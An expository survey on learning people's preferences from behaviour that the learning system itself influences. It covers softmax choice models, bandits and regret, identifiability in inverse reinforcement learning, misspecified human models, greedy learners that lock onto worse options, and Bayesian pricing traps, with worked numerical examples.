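# Learning preferences from behaviour that the learner itself influences

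## Inferring preferences from data that the learner helps to create

Preference learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they do, such as which film they watch, which route they drive, or which of two chatbot answers they pick. Economists and computer scientists have built a large theory of it, and most of that theory starts from data collected before the analysis began. But a system that learns preferences in order to act on them keeps showing people things, and their reactions become its next data. Such a system is usually called the learner, and the human whose preferences it infers is called the person. A learner can collect data without limit and still end up wrong about what people want.

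### The loop

Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, describe a Netflix user who looks at the recommendations, weighs them against her own impressions from the artwork, the synopsis or a friend's tip, and picks something to watch. Netflix records how it went and adjusts what it recommends to later users. Each turn of this loop has four steps:

1. The learner holds an estimate of how much people would like each film.
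2. It acts on the estimate, usually by displaying the films with the highest scores.
3. The person responds: plays a film, scrolls past, leaves a rating.
4. The learner adds the response to its data and updates the estimate.

The simulation model in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) has the same parts: a score for every user and item, a list of the top-scoring items, a rule for the user's choice, and retraining at intervals. Users in that model can also choose items outside the list. These choices are valuable data because the learner did not arrange them. In the simpler account given by the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), only recommended items receive feedback. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), even small distortions compound over time because the loop repeats.

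### Latent reward and the human model

The learner tries to estimate the latent reward r(a), a number for how much option a is really worth to the person. Nobody observes this reward, so the learner has to infer it from behaviour. This requires a human model, an assumed rule that turns latent reward into choices, clicks or ratings.

By far the most common human model is the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule or, in economics, the multinomial logit. If the person faces a set C of options, the chance that she picks option a is

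$$P(a \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{b \in C} e^{\beta r(b)}}$$

The person is more likely to choose options with higher reward, and the parameter β sets how much more likely. Suppose two films have latent rewards 2 and 1. With β = 1 the person picks the better one 73% of the time, with β = 3 about 95%, and with β = 0 only 50%. The logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities is β(r(a) − r(b)), so choices reveal only differences in reward, multiplied by β. Adding ten points to every film's reward would leave the choice probabilities unchanged. In the loop, the learner picks C, the set of options the person chooses from.

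*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two fields that use the softmax rule, which explain its randomness differently. Economists assume that a person always takes the option she likes best, but that her liking depends partly on passing tastes the observer cannot see. If those tastes follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, her choices follow the softmax rule exactly. Some computer scientists interpret the same randomness as error, and others as a built-in preference for varied behaviour. These explanations can give identical choice probabilities, so we cannot tell from the data which is right.

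Many choices also have later consequences. The first episode of a series is worth watching partly because of the tenth. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that starts from a known reward and looks for the behaviour that collects the most of it over time. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and infers the reward. The softmax rule still applies if one replaces r(a) with the value of the action, including everything it leads to later. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of the suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Training a chatbot on comparisons uses the same formula with only two options.

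### Acting and learning at once

In textbook inverse reinforcement learning, the observer only watches. The standard model of a system that must act while it learns is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. The learner has K options with unknown average rewards. In each round it chooses one and sees a noisy reward for that option only. The running example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) is a doctor who sees how a patient did on the treatment she gave, but not how the same patient would have done on another.

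Regret measures performance in a bandit problem. It is the total value lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best option a*:

$$\text{Reg}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl( r(a^*) - r(a_t) \bigr)$$

If the best option is worth 0.75 on average and the learner stays with one worth 0.5, it loses an average of 0.25 per round, or about 250,000 over a million rounds. Regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, is called linear regret, and it means the learner keeps making the same mistake. When people's tastes differ, no single film is best for everyone, so Schmit and Riquelme compare each user's pick with the best film for that user.

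To keep regret low, the learner has to both exploit and explore. Exploiting means choosing the action that looks best on current estimates, and exploring means taking an action for the information it yields even though another looks better. Foster and Rakhlin show that with K actions and T rounds, good exploration rules keep total regret to roughly the square root of KT, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows.

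The film service has a harder job than this model suggests, because it sees a person's clicks rather than a numerical reward like a slot machine's payout. To infer reward from a click, it needs a model of how the person chooses. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot in this position, which sees which options a human asks for but never sees the reward the human gets from them.

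An estimate is consistent if it converges to the truth as data accumulate. Chan and colleagues call a way of acting consistent if its average regret goes to zero. A learner can act consistently in this sense without having consistent estimates, since it can settle on the best film and never find out how much people would have liked the others.

### Why endless rounds can leave the answer open

Consistency is a property of a method, and it depends on identification, which is a property of the data. Data identify the latent reward if only one reward is compatible with their distribution, so that unlimited data would reveal it. If several rewards are compatible, the data identify it only partially. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of compatible rewards the feasible set. Different data or stronger assumptions can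 shrink this set, but a better algorithm cannot.

Definitions of identification usually assume infinite data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) is more careful and requires samples that are both infinite and exhaustive. When the learner helps to create the data, even infinitely many rounds don't guarantee exhaustive samples. At least four separate things can go wrong, and fixing one may do nothing for the others.

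A learner may show some options only finitely many times, even if it runs forever. The error in the estimate for a film shrinks with the number of times people have responded to that film, not with the total number of rounds. Suppose the chance of displaying a film in round t is 1/t. The service then displays it about 14 times in the first million rounds, and the count keeps growing without limit, so the service can eventually learn how much people like the film. If the chance is 1/t² instead, the expected number of displays is less than two however long the service runs, which is too few to learn this. A learner that always recommends its current favourite can drop a better film after a single unlucky rating, and *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) treats lasting failure of this kind as the normal case unless the structure of the problem prevents it.

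Even if every film collects unlimited responses, those responses may be biased. The people who choose an obscure film mostly expected to love it, so its average rating is a poor guide to what everyone else would think. More ratings from the same kind of viewer make the average more precise but don't remove the bias. Schmit and Riquelme proved in a simple model that, for this reason, scores built on plain averages can leave regret linear, even when the algorithm explores carefully. More exploration therefore won't fix this bias unless it also changes who watches which films.

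Even with plentiful and representative responses, many combinations of reward and human model may fit the data equally well. In the softmax formula, for example, rewards of 2 and 0 with β = 1 predict exactly the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0 with β = 2, so the choices alone don't reveal whether a person has strong tastes and chooses carelessly or has mild tastes and chooses carefully. This ambiguity is fairly harmless, but human models that allow systematic mistakes create worse ones, including some where a combination that fits the data reverses the person's preferences.

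Finally, the preference itself may change. The contextual bandit, a common recommendation algorithm, describes each user's taste by a fixed list of numbers and treats deviations as noise. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) analyses what happens when such an algorithm's recommendations change users' tastes. An average over a user's past behaviour may then describe a taste she no longer has. A deeper problem is that each person lives through only one history of recommendations, so no amount of her data shows what she would have come to like under another. Chan and colleagues raise a related case in which the latent reward is fixed but the person is still discovering it. Her early choices are then experiments, and a learner that treats them as settled preferences will draw the wrong conclusion.

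### Four standards of success

The harm these problems do depends on what the learner needs to know. It could need any of four things, each usually harder to learn than the one before.

The least demanding goal for an observer is to identify the best option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching a person whose average regret goes to zero. The observer simply predicts that the best option is the one the person chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1, however long the process runs. But the observer can't always learn the full set of rewards. If the person always picks option 1, her choices are optimal both if all options are equally good and if only option 1 has any value, so no amount of watching can distinguish the two cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove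 that any method of estimating the full set of rewards can stay wrong by a fixed amount per round.

A service may also need to rank all the options, for instance because it has to fill a row with ten titles or its licence for the favourite runs out. Ranking requires evidence about films that a well-served person seldom picks. This conflicts with keeping regret low, because a learner finds out less about the order of the other films as it gets better at displaying the best one.

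A ranking is still not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Knowing that someone prefers film A to B and B to C does not tell the service whether she would rather have B for certain or an even chance of A or C. For that it needs the sizes of the gaps, which leads to the next standard, recovering the reward up to harmless changes. A change is harmless if it makes no difference to the decisions at stake. Adding a constant to every option is harmless in this sense, and so is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number if the aim is to choose well. (It is not harmless for predicting how often people err, unless β changes to match.) For choices that unfold over time there is a less obvious case, potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put at the centre of their analysis.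 It replaces the reward R for moving from situation s to situation s′ by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. The extra terms act like a deposit, paid out on arrival and taken back on departure. Summed over a whole course of events they cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting point, so they cannot affect which course is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) draws out what this means for training on human comparisons: if people compare whole sequences of events by the softmax rule, and see everything that happens in them, their comparisons fix the total reward of each sequence up to a constant. That is enough to determine the best behaviour, though not necessarily the reward of each step.

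The most demanding standard is to predict how people would respond to a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, with little variation over time. Past data therefore contain no direct evidence on what a lower rate would do. Economists used car buyers' behaviour under the high tax to infer their preferences, then calculated how the same buyers would act under other rates. A film service faces the same task when it considers a ranking rule unlike any it has used.

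This is harder because a change to the reward that is harmless in one environment may matter in another. If reward depends only on the situation and the action, an adjustment that cancels out has to be averaged over where each action leads. It stops cancelling when actions lead somewhere different. Two rewards that explain every past choice equally well can then predict different behaviour, and Skalse and colleagues show that for some kinds of data the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment differs from the old. The standards are not strictly ordered, though. Rawat and Rust point to results showing that some predictions about new policies hold even when the data leave the reward partly undetermined.

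Whether preferences can be learned from a given body of data depends on the standard used. Skalse and colleagues consider data sufficient for a purpose if every reward that fits them leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Lazzati and Metelli replace this yes-or-no test with a quantity. For each decision the learner might take, they compute the largest loss under any reward in the feasible set, then choose the decision for which that loss is smallest. This smallest loss measures how uninformative the data are for that use. It can be close to zero for picking tonight's film and large for redesigning the service.

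## What choices reveal when the learner does not affect them

Suppose the learner observes a person without influencing her, and can see what she would choose in every situation, as often as it likes. A learner that does influence her can approach this much information by exploring well, but can never get more. So anything about her preferences that her choices don't settle here will also remain unsettled when the learner influences her.

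### One frequency, three explanations

A person picks film A over film B 75% of the time. Under the softmax rule, this frequency gives the reward gap multiplied by β:

$$\beta\,\bigl(r(A) - r(B)\bigr) = \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$$

The data identify only the product of β and the gap, so β = 1 with a gap of 1.10 fits as well as β = 2 with a gap of 0.55. A β of −1 with a gap of −1.10 fits equally well, and describes a person who prefers B but tends to choose A.

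Watching her for longer makes the estimate of 75% more precise but does not determine β. Adding more films does not determine even its sign, because reversing the sign of β and of every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A service that has to recommend one of the two films should pick A if β is 1 or 2, but B if β is −1. The data do not rule out a negative β, and hardly anyone would take one seriously only because we believe that people tend to choose what they prefer.

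### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem extends far beyond the softmax rule. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all her skill, habits and biases. A human model is the learner's assumption about the planner. Her behaviour π, a complete rule for what she does in every situation, is π = p(R). The observer knows π and the environment perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. It looks for pairs of a planner and a reward that produce π.

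Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. They prove this with a planner that outputs the behaviour whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, they also show that whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

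Machine learning has many impossibility results of this type, and a preference for simple explanations usually gets round them. The surprising part of the paper is that here it does not. The complexity of a pair, in their analysis, is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward gives π, so every pair that fits contains all the information in π. No such pair can be much simpler than π itself.
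2. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with the planner that always outputs π. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and has her grab the largest immediate reward. A third makes both of those negative, so that she hates everything she does and always seeks the smallest reward. Given π, a program can build any of these in a few extra lines.
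3. The true pair has a mirror image. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p does with its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Two minus signs hardly lengthen a program, so the reversed preferences are about as simple as the real ones.
4. The true pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones. It has to divide behaviour into taste and error, and π does not contain that division. People's own judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and the same person may change her mind when someone puts the other side's argument to her.

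Only the last step is a conjecture. The others are proved, assuming a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true pair could have the shortest program. The most damaging conclusion does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the true pair were the simplest, its mirror image would be almost as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting a program's running time as well as its length, or limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, but neither change solves the problem.

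A tie like this matters because a learner infers preferences in order to act on them. With the mirror-image reward, it would predict the person's choices perfectly and then act against her preferences. In physics the tie would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the theorem, points out that if two theories make the same predictions, either can be used to make them.

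### Assumptions that break the tie

The paper's answer is that the learner needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The softmax rule with a positive β is a strong assumption of this kind. It excludes the mirror image, but it also treats every mistake as random, while people make the same mistakes repeatedly. How weak the assumptions can be is still an open question.

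We could look at how the person reaches her decision. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. For this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see that she was calculating odds from the cards, we would know that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which part of her thinking represents the cards and which represents Bob, which is hard to work out for a human brain.

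Most researchers try to improve the human model instead. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes between adding known biases by hand and learning the model from data. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) summarises an example of each approach. Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, much as the theorem would suggest. Chan, Critch and Dragan assumed that the learner already knows the type of bias, in which case an irrational person can reveal her reward better than a perfectly rational one.

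### What stays open when the human model is right

Suppose now that the learner knows the correct human model, including β. For a single choice between two films this settles the matter, and the gap is 1.10. When choices have later consequences, some ambiguity remains, and how much depends on the type of data. Skalse and colleagues worked this out for the common types, assuming unlimited data:

| What the learner observes | What it still cannot determine |
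|---|---|
| Behaviour of a person who always takes the best actions | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |
| Behaviour of a softmax person | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Softmax comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping that treats all starting points alike, and rewards for events that can never occur |
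| Softmax comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards for impossible events only |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | Also the scale of the reward, and in some environments everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

People who make mistakes reveal more about the strength of their preferences than people who don't. Someone who never errs picks A over B every time, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 10. Someone who chooses according to the softmax formula with β = 1 picks A about 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and almost always when it is 10, so the learner can estimate the gap from her error rate. This only works if her errors follow this formula and the learner sees each comparison often enough to estimate that rate.

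For a softmax person, the remaining ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly what is missing. Take the observed behaviour π and assign any number v(s) to each situation s. Then the reward

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly that behaviour, where P(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a leads from s to s′. The number v(s) turns out to be the total value the person expects from situation s onwards. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With n situations and k actions there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each situation must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each situation.

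A choice reflects both what an action gives now and where it leads. Suppose a person chooses between a film and the first episode of a series, and the series leads to a second episode next week. With β = 1, the logarithm of the ratio of her choice probabilities is the gap in enjoyment tonight plus γ times the gap next week. If she picks the series 75% of the time, this sum is 1.10, but she could be enjoying tonight's episode or looking forward to the next one. Suppose her γ is 0.9, and a second person with the same tastes but a γ of 0.5 picks the series 67% of the time, which gives a sum of 0.70. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4 times next week's gap = 0.40, so next week's gap is 1 and tonight's is 0.2.

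Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the learner observes choices driven by the same reward under two known discount rates, or in two environments where actions lead to different places. At most one reward fits both cases, up to an added constant, if the cases differ enough that no adjustment to the expected values, other than adding constants, cancels out in both at once. Environments that only just meet this condition are of little practical use, because small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the reward.

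This is the most encouraging result in the theory for a learner that can vary the situations people face, but it depends on knowing the human model. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that if this model, which they call the planner, is unknown, observing the person in more environments may not help.

What choices reveal also depends on how people discount the future. The results above assume that each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ. Psychologists generally find that hyperbolic discounting, where a reward after t steps has weight 1/(1 + kt), fits people better. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the plan to join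 and exercise looks worthwhile from home, since −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym door, exercising no longer looks worthwhile, since −16 + 30/2 = −1. Of three people with these same rewards, one might stick to her plan and exercise, another might buy the membership and go home, and a third might never join because she foresees that she wouldn't exercise. The paper proves that for people who discount in this way, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to identify which policy is best for them, even if the human model is exactly right.

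### Hard decisions reveal more than easy ones

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show that a person's preferences can be easier to infer when she decides under uncertainty, even though the observer then has to account for what she knew as well as what she wanted. They study inverse decision theory, in which an observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions and infers how she weighs one type of mistake against the other.

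Their main example is an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack. She assigns a loss of c to treating a healthy patient and a loss of 1 − c to missing a heart attack. If q is the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so she should treat whenever q is at least c. If she treats a patient with a 12% probability of a heart attack and sends home one with an 8% probability, then c is between 0.08 and 0.12, and she considers a missed heart attack roughly nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the tests were always conclusive, she would treat every patient having a heart attack and nobody else, whatever the value of c, so her decisions would reveal nothing about it.

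The number of decisions an observer needs depends on how many cases are borderline. To find c within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to see

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where p_c measures how densely the probabilities q cluster around c. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c within 0.05 with 95% confidence. With a tenth as many borderline cases, it takes about 740. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can do much better. With no uncertainty at all, for any method there is some value of c that it will miss by a wide margin at least half the time, however many decisions it sees.

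The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. Suppose a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best possible use of them. If the observer knows this, it can recover c exactly, using the same formula with q recalculated from what she looks at. If the observer has to find out which information she ignores, it needs a further technical condition and more decisions, with the number growing as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. If it knows only that her decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, even unlimited data do not identify c.

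This is consistent with the impossibility theorem. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a correct decision is better than an incorrect one, which rules out the mirror-image doctor who wants her patients to die. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor acts on them given the information she uses.

### When the human model is slightly wrong

In practice, every model of human behaviour is wrong somewhere. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that a complete model would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. So it is important to know whether a roughly correct model leads to a roughly correct reward. The answers so far assume fixed data and do not cover a learner that influences the data by using its wrong model to decide what to show next.

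Hong and colleagues show that when actions can vary continuously, for any assumed human model and any finite set of observations, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction is artificial because it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions in the data. Under a smoothness condition that rules this out, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the human model. Roughly, the condition requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch. They also give a simple navigation problem where this seemingly mild condition fails.

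They then tested the idea on simulated people who overestimated their control over events, cared too much about the near future, or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then moved the assumed human model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. As the model became more accurate, so did the inferred position of the pad, and they saw no sign that small errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred reward.

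Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the numerical distance between two rewards, because a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank every policy in opposite order. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. A learner that assumes β = 1 when the truth is β = 2 makes no error by this measure. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about where the person's actions lead, its error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, a level at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common.

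Potential shaping explains why. The potentials it adds to the reward cancel out only if the learner assumes the person's discount rate. If the person's γ is 0.98 and the learner assumes 0.99, a hundredth of the potential is left over at each step. Potentials do not affect the behaviour that the learner's model predicts, so the data do not limit their size, and the leftovers can be larger than the real reward.

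These results seem to clash, because Hong and colleagues' bound, which guarantees a small error for a small mistake, also covers a wrong discount rate. They differ in what the learner knows about the reward beforehand. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, and in their experiments the unknown is a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the reward can't contain hidden deposits. Skalse and Abate mostly allow every possible reward and ask about the worst case. They agree that a narrower set of candidates might avoid some of their negative results, as long as it includes the true reward. That is easy to ensure for a landing pad but much harder for a service that wants to know what people like to watch, and a good fit to people's past choices won't necessarily show that the true reward is missing.

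## Learners that always act on their current best guess

The results so far assumed that the learner can see what a person would choose in every situation, but a film service sees only reactions to the films it shows. Suppose it always shows the film it currently estimates the person will like most, which researchers call greedy behaviour or pure exploitation. If the service overrates a film, it shows that film, collects disappointing reactions and lowers its estimate. But it stops showing films it underrates, so it gets no new reactions to them and its estimates stay too low.

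A service that always shows the film with the higher share of likes can settle permanently on the worse of two films. Suppose people like film A with probability 0.7 and film B with probability 0.5, and the service first tries each film on one viewer. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A's first viewer dislikes it and B's first viewer likes it. A's share of likes is then 0. B's share will drift towards 0.5 but can never reach 0, because it always includes that first like, so the service never shows A again and loses 0.2 likes per round on average. This case alone contributes an expected loss of 0.03 likes per round, or 30,000 likes over a million rounds.

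The full loss is larger. If both first viewers dislike what they see, which also has probability 0.15, the service picks at random until one film gets a like and then stays with that film, which is B five times out of twelve. This raises the probability of settling on B to at least 0.21, and the expected loss to more than 0.04 per round. The service would not discover its mistake from later data, because its estimate for B converges to the correct value while its estimate for A rests on a handful of viewers at most.

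Many systems are still greedy, for reasons that *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* lists. Exploration burdens current users mostly for the benefit of later ones, it makes software more complicated, and a platform cannot force users to try anything when they choose for themselves. A chatbot that learns from people's comparisons of its own answers can face a similar shortage of evidence, since nobody compares answers that it never gives.

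### Starting with more ratings

Trying each film only once is an extreme case. If ten people try each film first, the probability that all ten dislike A is about six in a million. But the service will still abandon A for good if A's early average falls a little below B's and B's average never drops to that level afterwards.

Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandit Social Learning* that this is far more likely than a run of ten failures. If a greedy learner starts with N trials of each of two options, and the gap between the options is below about 1/√N, the probability that it never chooses the better one again is at least a constant times 1/√N. For two nearly equal films, increasing the initial trials of each from 100 to 10,000 therefore lowers this minimum probability only tenfold. If the gap is much wider, the initial trials will usually show which film is better.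 So with plenty of initial data, the films that a service wrongly abandons tend to be only slightly better than the ones it keeps.

Banihashem and colleagues model customers who read reviews. The customers arrive one at a time, see all earlier ratings, pick one of two products and leave a rating. No customer has a reason to try the worse-rated product for the sake of later customers. If everyone picks the product with the higher average rating, the customers together behave exactly like a greedy algorithm, even though the platform only displays honest reviews.

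The result also covers customers who don't simply compare averages. A customer may give a product any score within √(η/n) of its average rating, where n is the number of ratings and a larger η allows a wider range. Optimists use the top of this range and pessimists the bottom, while others may be swayed by recent ratings or favour one product. If η stays fixed as the number of customers grows, the expected loss per customer does not go to zero.

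Suppose people like two films with probabilities 0.52 and 0.50, but by chance only 45 of the first 100 viewers liked the better one. With η = 0.16, an optimistic learner adds a bonus of 0.04 to that film's average of 0.45, giving it a score of 0.49. If the other film's score stays above 0.49, as it may well, nobody watches the better film again, and its bonus stays at 0.04 because it gets no new ratings. UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm, avoids this by making η grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

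Pessimism does not help. Banihashem and colleagues prove the same lower bound on the probability of failure for pessimists as for customers who compare averages. Optimism does help, even if few people have it. If a share q of the T customers are optimists, the total expected loss is, up to constant factors, at most

$$T e^{-c\eta} + \frac{\eta}{q}$$

where c is a positive constant. The first term is the continuing loss, which shrinks quickly as the optimists become more optimistic. The share q affects only the second term, which does not grow with T. If one customer in a hundred is an optimist instead of all of them, the bound on the one-off cost is a hundred times larger, but the bound on the continuing loss is the same. A later paper, *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), stresses that such groups still need exploration even when individual members may explore for themselves.

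### Prices at which sales reveal nothing

Economists encountered this problem decades earlier in pricing. A shop sees whether customers buy at the price it charges, but not whether they would have bought at another. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, asked whether a seller who experiments in the best possible way will always find the best price. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) recount in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that the answer was no, and that Rothschild called this outcome incomplete learning. His seller is not greedy, since it considers the value of information. But it values present profits more than distant ones, so at some point another experiment is no longer worth its cost.

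Statisticians studied certainty equivalence, the rule of estimating whatever is unknown and then acting as if the estimates were exact. Taylor and Anderson (1976), in *Some Experimental Results on the Statistical Properties of Least Squares Estimates*, simulated the rule in a linear model with two unknowns. The decisions converged to the right value, although the separate estimates of the two unknowns converged very slowly, if at all. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, then found a counterexample in which the decisions can converge to the wrong value, at the edge of the permitted range.

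It is also possible to get stuck in the middle of the range, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, show with a seller who knows that demand follows one of two straight lines. The probability that a customer buys at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p (steep demand) or 0.8 − 0.3p (flat demand):

| Price | Chance of a sale if demand is steep | Chance of a sale if demand is flat |
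|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (best if demand is steep) | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.33 (best if demand is flat) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The seller starts by thinking both lines are equally likely. It charges each customer the price with the highest expected revenue under its current belief, then updates the belief by Bayes' rule. If it ever assigned flat demand a probability of exactly 2/3, it would charge 1.00. At that price the chance of a sale is the same under both lines, so no customer's decision would change the belief, and the seller would charge 1.00 forever.

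The seller can also reach this belief from a different starting belief. As the belief nears 2/3, the price nears 1.00 and each sale provides less information, so the belief moves in smaller steps. Harrison and colleagues prove that with linear demand it can never cross 2/3. A belief that starts at 1/2 can therefore end only at 2/3 or at 0, where the seller is certain that demand is steep. Under Bayes' rule, the expected final belief equals the starting belief, so the probability P of ending at 2/3 satisfies P × 2/3 = 1/2, which gives P = 3/4. The seller always gets stuck at 2/3 if demand is flat, because it cannot become certain of something false, and gets stuck there half the time if demand is steep.

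At a price of 1.00 the seller earns 0.50 per customer, about 8% less than it could if demand is steep and about 6% less if it is flat. In simulations, the total loss equalled the ideal revenue from 14.5 customers after 250 customers, and from 27.4 after 500. The seller can get stuck without a misleading first impression like the one in the film example. It gets stuck even though it can collect unlimited sales data, because nearly all the data come from prices close to 1.00.

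The seller can prevent this with a small change, which is to charge a test price of 0.50 whenever its belief is within 0.3 of 2/3. Its total loss over 2,000 customers then falls to the ideal revenue from about four customers. Some greedy sellers don't need a test price. In a second example, with curved demand, the greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the belief changes, so it skips the uninformative price of 0.95 and the seller learns the truth quickly.

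Another remedy, from Keskin and Zeevi, is to estimate from a limited window of past observations. Estimates from fewer observations fluctuate more, so the decisions keep varying too. They prove that a suitably chosen window avoids incomplete learning in a fairly general class of problems, without deliberate experiments.

### Decoys

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* gives the general condition under which greedy learning fails. In its basic setting, the learner has K options and a finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. The list expresses what the learner knows in advance, such as that two rewards add up to a known number. After every round, the greedy learner finds the candidate that best fits all observed rewards by least squares, then takes the option with the highest reward under that candidate.

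A decoy is a false candidate that is right about the one option it recommends, when that option is not really the best. If r is the true reward function and a* the best option, a decoy r_d that recommends option b satisfies

$$r_d(b) = r(b) < r(a^*)$$

In the film example, "A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.5" is a decoy. A learner that accepts it shows B, finds that half the viewers like B, as predicted, and has no reason to revise its estimates. "A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.6" is also false but is not a decoy, because showing B would reveal the error.

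The paper calls a problem self-identifiable if learning the exact value of any inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If a decoy recommends an inferior option b, then learning b's value cannot show that b is inferior, because b would be the best option if the decoy were true. Conversely, if learning b's value does not rule out that b is best, then some candidate gives b that value and ranks it first, and this candidate is a decoy.

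The two-film problem becomes self-identifiable if the service knows that the two values add up to 1.2. If B is worth 0.5, then A must be worth 0.7, so A is the better film. Suppose again that A's first viewer dislikes it and B's first viewer likes it. The service shows B, and five of its first ten viewers like it. Given the known sum, the least-squares estimates from all eleven reactions are about 0.56 for B and 0.64 for A. The service switches to A, even though the only person who has seen A disliked it, because the known sum makes reactions to B evidence about A.

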